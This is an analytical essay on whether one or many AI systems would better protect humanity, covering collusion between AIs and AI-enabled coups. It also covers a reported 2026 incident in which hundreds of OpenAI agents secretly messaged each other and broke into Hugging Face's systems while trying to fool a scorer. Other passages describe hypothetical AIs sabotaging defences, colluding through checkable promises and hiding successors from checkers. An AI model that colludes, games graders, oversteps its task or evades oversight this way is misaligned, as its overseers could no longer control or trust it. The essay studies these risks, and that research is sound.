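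Such an authority need not be a tyranny. The people it governs or their elected representatives could decide its goals, and even a superintelligent machine in that role might only guarantee security and a few other background conditions. Bostrom adds that such a machine might choose to go almost unnoticed in daily life, and that a singleton needn't have the rigidity or urge to expand associated with large bureaucracies. He thinks civilisation on Earth will more likely than not end up with some kind of singleton, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations.

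A binding agreement could have some of the same effects with less central power. States might agree on minimum human oversight of automated companies, or on a common tax on AI profits so that no country could attract business with a lower rate. They could still compete over everything else. But the agreement would have to cover everyone who could gain by breaking it, and somebody would have to detect and punish violations. The more tempting it is to cheat, the more power the enforcer would need, which would bring it closer to being a singleton.

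### When one winner would be better

Bostrom's argument against competition supports setting up a single authority, or singleton, in advance more than it supports letting one project win the race. One harm he thinks a singleton could prevent is a single state or elite group gaining a decisive advantage in AI and using it against the rest of humanity. He notes that such a group might form a singleton of its own, but that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

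Victory by one project wouldn't restore the need for human work either. A ruler with an AI workforce and an AI army would need its population as little as competing states would, and its subjects couldn't move to a rival state. The loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore threatens people under a singleton too. Once people had nothing the ruler needed, they would have to rely on the singleton's constitution, or on the goals of its AI, to protect them.

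Competition between states also limits some kinds of failure. Bostrom points out that if a state ruins its economy, other countries may overtake it and people may leave, and that better-run societies can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

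Trying to create a singleton by force could cause a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that competition would preserve 30% of what people value, a good singleton all of it and a bad one none. If the winner's AI has a 70% chance of being aligned, and an aligned winner has a 50% chance of governing well, a singleton would preserve 35% on average, slightly more than competition. A 20% risk that the attempt leads to a ruinous war lowers this to 28%, slightly less than competition. The chance of good government matters as much here as the chance of alignment, and solving the technical problem does not make good government more likely, since an AI that perfectly obeyed a cruel ruler would end the competition and make the cruelty harder to escape.

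## The case that many competitors protect human values

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable AI system is aligned, which is a reason not to depend on just one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein develop this idea in a draft about what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single AI is to dominate the rest. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, which is alignment in the wide sense. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share those values. They tentatively conclude that people would be safer with the large population.

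### One friend or one enemy

The case for many competitors depends on how many aligned systems people need. Suppose there are ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance that all ten are is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If one aligned system can protect people from the other nine, people are more than six times as likely to be safe with ten systems as with one. But if one misaligned system can destroy humanity whatever the others do, disaster is almost certain with ten systems, and people would be far safer with a single system that has a 10% chance of being aligned.

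| Aligned systems that people need, out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |
| All 10 | One in ten billion |

On these figures, ten systems give people better odds than one if people need two aligned systems, but not if they need three. Adding more systems makes the outcome more certain, whether good or bad. With 100 systems, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned but only about a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are.

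The number of AI allies people need probably depends on the kind of harm. If one AI manipulates a market or spreads lies before an election, other systems can expose it and people can repair some of the damage, but nobody can recall a virus that one AI has released.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a "critical mass" of aligned systems to be enough. They add that people might have some influence even if most systems were misaligned, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But they also see a danger that people may die as bystanders if AI systems fight long wars with each other, even though many of the systems are aligned. A single winner wouldn't pose this danger, and they accept that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer.

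### When the systems share their flaws

The 65% figure also assumes that each system fails independently of the others. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubts this in the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. He adds that an AI can come to act like another AI whose output is in its training data.

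Suppose every company uses the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that the method is sound. If it is sound, each system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and if it isn't, none has any. Each system still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten is aligned is just under 20%, compared with 65% if their outcomes were independent. If the method alone determined whether systems were aligned, all ten would be aligned or none would, and having ten would be exactly as safe as having one. Compared with independent outcomes, that would be worse if people needed only one aligned system, but much better if they needed all ten. The argument depends on diversity, which companies add to only if they train their systems differently.

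Competition could also make developers rush, lowering each system's 10% chance of success. If people need only one ally and failures are independent, ten rushed systems would still be safer than one unrushed system unless rushing cut each system's chance to about 1%. With the shared method, halving the chance that the method is sound would be enough to remove the advantage of having ten systems.

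An AI ally also has to be strong enough to help. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. If so, aligned AIs would tend to be weaker than misaligned ones.

### Seizing power without supporters

An AI can also be dangerous because someone deliberately made it serve only them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, the group would not need their cooperation. A head of government could use AI systems that openly obey no one else. An executive at an AI company could secretly make its AI systems loyal to himself, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the successors they design. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking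 into computers.

Rival projects offer some protection against secret loyalties and exclusive access. Their staff know how to look for hidden behaviour in a competitor's system and gain by exposing it, and their own AI can help others defend themselves. Competition does much less to stop a head of government who already commands the army. Even if ten companies supplied the army's AI, all the systems would follow that person's illegal orders unless their makers had trained them to refuse.

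A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a person who attempts a coup with AI makes it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust AI systems to do the work and can't easily use people to control them. Preventing such coups therefore also gives some protection against AI takeover.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI, and compares merged and separate projects on racing, security and the concentration of power. China would still develop its own AI, so a merged Western project would not automatically be a singleton.

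A merger would end competition between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still race each other. Governments could instead keep the companies separate and regulate them to reduce the pressure to race. Competition can also be useful, because it gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also prefer safer products, if they can tell which products are safer.

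The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down just before AI became superhuman. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A very large project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

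Security depends largely on preventing the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it can't say which effect is larger. Several companies could be secure enough if the government helped them or set strict standards.

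The clearest difference is that a single leading project would concentrate power more. A company with competitors has to sell good systems to stay in business, so its customers get access to advanced AI. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work closely with one government, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice abuse.

Rules could limit a single project's power. For example, they might allow it to do only the first and most expensive stage of training, while many private companies adapt the resulting models and sell access to them. But whoever controls the project might later repeal or ignore these rules, whereas a competing company would soon lose its income if it stopped selling access.

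Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but stresses that it is very unsure. Its view depends partly on Davidson and Hadshar's belief that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher and that one project would be more careful could reasonably prefer a merger. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, accepts that having several projects may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

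Davidson and Hadshar think the number of projects matters less than how well people govern them. One of their proposals is a law to keep followers close to the leader by requiring it to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that buyers would then be behind by about a third of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is close enough to help with defence, although the gap in ability might still matter a great deal during a phase of very fast progress.

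### Making the world harder to attack

Having several projects protects people only if the weaker ones can defend against the strongest. Much of the writing in favour of a multipolar outcome is therefore about defensive technology.

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann (2025) lists the dangers of having one central authority and of having many projects. A central authority might fix its values permanently, stop improving, or attract ruthless people who want to run it. It would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many independent groups would, and a single failure could affect everyone. With many projects, more people would have access to dangerous technology, and someone might always be trying to take over. Duettmann argues that people have put too little work into reducing the dangers of having many projects, though she doesn't claim to have shown that these dangers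 are smaller.

Her example of a sturdy design is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Each program running on it can reach only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, so a hacker who breaks into one program doesn't automatically get control of the others. Engineers have proved mathematically that this separation works, and vehicles and other autonomous machines protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

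Duettmann also suggests that AI could help competitors make agreements they couldn't otherwise trust. If two AI negotiators can read each other's code, each can check how the other will act before committing. Critch's company directors, for example, might then trust their rivals to keep holding oversight meetings. This would work only if each side actually ran the code it showed.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the case for defence to a biological attack. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, the dominant AI secretly infects most people with biological weapons and then sets them off. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve, even though people in it have cured cancer and ageing. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories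 by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

Buterin estimates that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests that quickly told people they were infected could cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response could cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce the spread 18-fold, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be just about enough, but a tenfold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's overall range, would not.

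Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose and would face a good chance of at least partial failure. But Buterin's defences work only if the attacker can't disable them first. He wants local authorities to run physical security using systems that the leading AI doesn't control, and he expects AI to find nearly all the flaws in critical software before release. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what they read. In a short crisis, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key company staff to have one.

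Buterin therefore wants technology to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, but he still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced chips. He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

### Whether attack would outpace defence

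Some threats spread more easily than the protection against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then copies itself, whereas people have to make vaccines and give them to one person at a time. They think defenders have a better chance in cyberspace, where both attack and defence can operate at AI speed.

Even there, the balance may depend on each side's effort. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance they found the same one, so the attacker almost always gets in. If the defender finds and repairs 99, an attacker who finds one at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw that remains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that greater investment can shift the advantage from attack to defence in this way. Buterin's hopes for software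 depend on defenders reaching that point before a capable attacker strikes.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this race into a simple model. The first AI wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If the second AI lags by 15 days and needs three days to prepare a defence, it is safe 18 days after the first AI could start preparing, so it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it lags by 60 days and the attack takes six, it can't prepare a defence in time. They tentatively think attacks will probably take less time to prepare than defences, and less time than the lag. Their model therefore makes the multipolar outcome they prefer look unlikely.

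The length of the takeoff doesn't affect this comparison, because both AIs take equally long to complete it. A ten-year takeoff could therefore still have a single winner if the second AI was three months behind and the first could attack within a week. But this depends on the second AI being unable to defend itself until its own takeoff is complete. Christiano expects slightly weaker AI to be useful for defence throughout the takeoff, and if he is right, the second AI can prepare long before the first is ready to attack.

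Kokotajlo thought that defenders six months behind a superintelligence would probably lose, since it could invent an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations. He would have been more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader during the intelligence explosion. Davidson replied that both a takeover and the physical defences against it would take years, so a six-month delay seemed acceptable. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin, one speaker describes a worse case for defenders, in which somebody makes a sudden leap and then finds every later improvement first.

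The defenders also need an AI they can trust. Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all on the same side, so they could refuse to build a crucial defence, or could build it badly. Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI and human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence, because an AI could run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and people who suspected it would struggle to convince everyone else. He agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on building defences.

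People also might not build defences in time. Yudkowsky noted in the same discussion that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots before such cases appeared. Kokotajlo thought protection couldn't always replace enforcement, because societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour. He wanted states to regulate AGI together, which would be a single authority only in the loose sense that the UN Security Council is one.

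### Copying the winning strategy

People could survive competition with AI and still lose most of their influence. In his 2019 essay on what he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano asked how much influence over the future they might keep. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should expect to end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would together keep about 99%.

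The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. They would need aligned AI that was just as capable. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move is never a disadvantage, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves.

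People have a more complicated aim than an AI with one fixed goal, because they don't yet know what they will want in the distant future. This need not put them at a disadvantage. If an unaligned AI gains influence by buying power stations, people can buy power stations too and decide later what to do with the electricity.

Applied to the earlier example, the assumption suggests that if one of ten equally strong AI systems is aligned, the people it serves might keep about a tenth of the future. The case is weaker for a minority than for a majority, though, because the other nine systems could combine against the tenth and divide its share. (Whether unaligned systems could cooperate more easily than people is a separate dispute.)

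Christiano described several ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that aligned AI may be less capable than unaligned AI, which could then use strategies that aligned systems couldn't find or carry out. Making the assumption true is therefore partly a task for alignment research, which would have to produce aligned systems that are as good at gaining influence as any others.

People are also physically fragile. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus, but people may have no equally serious threat to make against software with copies in many places. People would also have to spend resources on clean air, food and shelter, while an AI could spend those resources on growth. Buterin's defences would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

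Another difficulty is that many people care more about the near future than an AI might, so they may spend what they have while the AI invests. In response, Christiano counted only people's long-term preferences, so that someone who cares little about the distant future counts for less in dividing it. Wei Dai objected that people might, after careful thought, wish they had cared more. Even if they lost influence only once, at the start, they could lose much of what they would later have valued.

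Wei Dai also worried that an aligned AI may have to respect its user's wishes even when the user makes ordinary mistakes, while an unaligned AI can plan without that restriction and exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI would choose the strategy, using everything it knew about which resources would be useful later. The user would tell it to make money, rather than to start a car company, and to make sure that he stayed in control of the company and its profits. This makes the AI more competitive, but the user has to rely on it for plans that he may not be able to understand.

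Finally, people could give their influence away. Christiano was particularly concerned that they might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers knew how to build aligned systems, some people might not try to, and their share of the future would go to the values of whatever they built instead.

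## The case that rival AI systems would side with each other

Competing AI systems can protect people only if they actually oppose one another. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes decentralised technology, hopes in its book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. A reply to the book, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), raises the worry that the AIs might restrain each other but still rule over people unchecked. Similarly, the branches of an empire's government can balance each other while all of them exploit a colony that has no vote.

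### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the natural result is that the superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with people. To join such an agreement, each party must be able to tell whether the others will keep it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do this by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably.

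His example is an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People ask it to design microscopic machines, then ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker able to verify this commitment has a reason to accept. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, built so that a superhuman checker can see it will divide the universe between designer and checker.

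If Yudkowsky is right, people gain little from having 20 powerful AI systems instead of one, and what matters is whether the systems are aligned. His argument holds only if the AIs can make promises that other AIs can rely on, they gain more by excluding people than by dealing with them, and no system able to spoil the plan cares enough about people to refuse.

### Promises that another AI can check

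Two short computer programs can inspect each other and confirm what each will do. Today's AI systems are much harder to inspect, because training produces billions of numbers and nobody can tell their combined effect by reading them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano predicts that early AI systems will find this no easier than people do, and will have to judge one another by watching behaviour, with the same kinds of tools and reasoning that people use. He accepts that Yudkowsky often identifies things that matter in the long run, but objects that Yudkowsky assumes they matter soon.

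If Christiano is right, people can still take part in the bargaining. An AI that judges its partners by their past conduct can judge a government or a company the same way, although people would negotiate far more slowly.

The best way to predict an AI from its behaviour would be to run a copy of it, offer the copy the proposed deal a thousand times, and see what it does. Rival developers try hard to keep their models' weights from each other, so an AI would usually have no copy of a competitor's system to test. But it can predict its own copies well by considering what it would do in their place, so copies should find it easier to trust each other than rivals would.

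Two AIs could avoid having to trust each other by building a joint successor, as in Yudkowsky's second method, but each would have to be sure that the successor would divide things as agreed. For that, they would need to know how to build a powerful system that reliably pursues a chosen goal. This is the alignment problem, which people had failed to solve when they built these two AIs. Misaligned AIs might solve it eventually, but until they do, a badly built successor is as dangerous to them as it is to people.

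Duettmann proposes AI negotiators that read code as a way for rivals to trust each other. These negotiators could also help AI systems make agreements against their owners.

### What the AIs would gain

Two AIs can have a common interest in escaping human control even if their goals differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will discover that both are misaligned and replace them. If the AIs would otherwise divide the world equally, each can expect a quarter of it by waiting. If a joint takeover has an 80% chance of success and they split the proceeds equally, each can expect 40%. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from cooperating, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Developers can't yet set AIs' goals precisely enough to make them exactly opposite.

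This explains why the AIs might combine, but not why they would leave people out. People are potential allies too, and a weak ally asks for less. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's resources and people control the other 10%. Suppose also that the stronger side always wins without losses, and that the winners divide everything in proportion to the resources they contributed.

| Alliance | First AI | Second AI | People |
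|---|---|---|---|
| The two AIs against people | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First AI and people against the second AI | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Second AI and people against the first AI | 0% | 82% | 18% |

Each AI would do best by siding with people against the other AI. If the two AIs were nearly equal in power, people could then determine which one prevailed, even if people were much weaker than either.

But the other AI can make people the same offer. If each AI has an even chance of being the one people choose, it can expect only 41% on average, compared with a guaranteed 50% from a pact against people. So the AIs should make the pact if they can bind themselves to it. If they can't, each will be tempted to break it and will know that the other is too. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim about promises.

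The damage from fighting also matters. If a war between the two AIs would destroy 40% of everything, the winner's 82% would be worth only 49% of what existed before. An AI would end up with slightly more after an easy victory over people. But people control far more than a tenth of the world's resources early in a takeoff, including the chips and power stations that AI systems run on, so excluding them then would be difficult and dangerous.

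Tipping the balance could still end badly for people. Once their AI ally had defeated its rival, it would hold 82% of everything, and nothing in the arrangement would prevent an unaligned ally from taking people's 18% as well. This strategy is safe only if the ally is aligned or people can restrain it after the war.

### Whether one of them would refuse

An aligned AI would not want to join a plot against people, and it could warn them. The more systems a plot needs, the more likely one is to refuse. If each system has an independent 5% chance of refusing and telling people, a plot between two has a 90% chance of staying secret, but a plot among 20 has only a 36% chance. But if a shared training method led all the systems to make the same choice, the plot would have a 95% chance of staying secret however many took part.

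In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that people can create conditions that make collusion difficult. He writes that collusion tends to get harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and more adversarial. His examples of such roles include auditors, competitors, specialists and "red teams", which attack a system to find its faults. Developers have practical reasons to use systems in all these roles anyway. Drexler concludes that people could safely use even superintelligent question-answering systems for AI safety work.

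His proposal is a better fit for systems that answer a question and then stop than for the leading agents of rival companies, which may run for weeks and send each other messages as part of their work. A developer can prevent its auditing AI from communicating with the AI it audits, but it can't easily do that for two AIs that are negotiating a contract.

Besides refusing, an aligned AI could help by bargaining for people. As in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, one aligned system among 20 equals might keep about a twentieth of the future for people, provided the other 19 prefer bargaining with it to war. The ability to make binding promises, which makes the other systems dangerous, would help protect that share. A twentieth of everything a superintelligence could reach might be far more than humanity owns today. But if none of the 20 is aligned, no system will bargain for people.

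### Rewarding AI systems for catching each other

Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky concentrates on what the AIs would want, while most realistic plans for using one AI to check another don't require the checker to have its own reason to do so. Developers can use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to raise its score, to select systems that are good at competing. For example, they can keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals.

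Christiano says people would then be defeated only if the AIs were disposed to cooperate with each other and nothing that people can verify and reward worked as a check. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between these two separate claims as if establishing either were enough.

The disagreement is then about whether good behaviour in training would continue when the stakes were real. An AI checker might find every flaw in ten thousand practice designs and still approve the one that would free it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI first seriously considers overthrowing its creators when it expects to succeed. He thinks training it in a safe imitation of that situation would teach it only patchy habits, which would break once it became superintelligent. Christiano thinks developers can keep training their systems as ability rises gradually, so that each generation faces conditions only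 slightly different from those before.

The pace of the takeoff affects how convincing this reply is. If ability rises over several years, developers can test whether AI systems still check each other reliably after each modest improvement, and fix the checking when it fails. If most of the rise comes in a few weeks, the last successful test may have involved much weaker systems. Christiano treats these checks as temporary. He thinks AI systems that check each other are useful because they can help people solve alignment before incredibly powerful unaligned systems are running anywhere. He agrees that after that point people would have very little chance of keeping control.

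### From several powers to one

AI systems able to make binding agreements might also stop being separate powers. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how a world with several powers after takeoff could later become a singleton. One power might make a second technological leap that the others couldn't match, or the powers might unite by treaty.

The treaty would be attractive because rivalry uses up resources. Suppose two equal powers each devote a fifth of their resources to guarding against the other. If they jointly created an enforcer they both trusted, and it took few resources to build and run, each would have about a quarter more for its own goals. The superintelligence hidden in Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would be such an enforcer, and once it had divided the universe, a single authority would have replaced the two powers.

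A balance of power at the end of takeoff may therefore be temporary. If the rival AIs merge, how people fare depends on whom the AIs serve. If each AI faithfully represents a state, the merger is a treaty between states and may give their citizens lasting peace. If the AIs serve only themselves, people lose whatever protection the rivalry gave them, and no outside power is left to reverse the terms. This gives people a reason to reach their own agreements while they can still enforce them.

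### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents worked together in a way the company had not allowed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. It had given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Some found a way to leave one another messages, and a group of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

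Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in about five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

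The agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for taking shortcuts, and they were looking for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI was in fact using no such scorer. When an AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and a wish to help other agents in 21. (Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.)

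Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in, although agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which went through with it.

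This weakens the case for expecting one conspirator in 20 to give the others away. But the 1,300 transcripts aren't 1,300 independent trials, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had no reason to be rivals, because one could pass its test without making another fail. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of one model may side with each other against instructions, but very little evidence about what the AIs of competing companies would do.

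It also suggests that copies can cooperate without the elaborate promises in Yudkowsky's argument. Agents gave away discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. These volunteers often had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then gave in when others urged it on. Another abandoned a risky experiment because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed what the group would learn.

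Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only late, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to verify their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages, a tiny part of the total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it. Even a verified signature only identifies the sender and doesn't guarantee that it will keep its word.

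Yudkowsky expects a system of sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to behave as a single agent. These agents did so only partly. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. But agents also ignored requests to wait and interfered with each other's work, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. A check between agents did work in another case, when an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first one obeyed.

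The investigation had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to analyse most of it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They didn't notice it lying about the agents, but couldn't rule that out. An AI from another developer would have been a more independent reviewer, with mistakes less likely to favour the agents.

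Chan and colleagues treat the incident as a warning about loss of control. They think more capable agents might keep operating outside their developers' computers and form lasting networks that are hard to contain. Such a network would threaten a balance of power more if agents from several companies joined it, because each company would be relying on rivals whose systems were on the same side as its own.

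### Testing actual rivals

An experiment could separate the effect of being copies from the effect of being AIs on whether two systems side with each other. One AI would write software containing a hidden flaw, and a second would inspect it for a human. Both would earn points if the flaw got through, but the inspector would earn more by reporting it. Researchers would run the test with copies of one model, with different models from one developer, and with models from competing developers. They would let the two AIs communicate privately beforehand in only half the runs, to distinguish an inspector that hid the flaw from one that missed it.

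Suppose private communication raised the share of flaws that got through by 50 percentage points among copies of the same model but by only five among competitors' models. Drexler's advice to use diverse systems would then look sound, and companies should have a rival's AI inspect their own. If the rise were about 50 points in both cases, having several developers would offer little protection against collusion.

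Researchers could test Yudkowsky's mechanism directly by letting each AI run a copy of the other to see how the copy responds to a proposed deal. If this made collusion between competitors' models much more common, that would support his view that verifiable promises help AIs collude. The AIs would also have to believe that the choice was real, since a system that knew it was being tested might behave well only during the test.

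Superintelligences might collude even if current models failed to, so repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would be more informative. If copies of the same model continued to collude much more than competing models did, people could go on using rival systems as checks for a while. If that gap narrowed with every generation, they would have some idea of how long they had left to find a better safeguard.

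## Evidence on whether AI research is starting to accelerate itself

Most of the evidence comes from AI developers, because the research happens on their own chips and they choose what to publish. Their figures mainly show how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Even a much faster pace could level off instead of sustaining itself.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code by itself.

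The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. It also found that human review of the extra code had become a new bottleneck.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure that covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

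Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. For example, a rater that sees only the records could give AI too much credit, because agents leave detailed records of everything they do, while a researcher may decide what to work on during a walk.

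Even at face value, the 26% figure does not by itself imply a large speedup in research. If it were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, not counting Claude's help with the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was by then using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

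OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

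One of OpenAI's observations doesn't depend on an AI judge. Researchers have been posting fewer requests in a main channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for them. Agents therefore seem to be solving problems that used to hold up researchers. OpenAI still expects overall progress to speed up less than the activity it measures.

### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

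Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the program was to begin with, so it doesn't mean real training could become 52 times as fast.

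Agents have also done well at a less tightly defined problem. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

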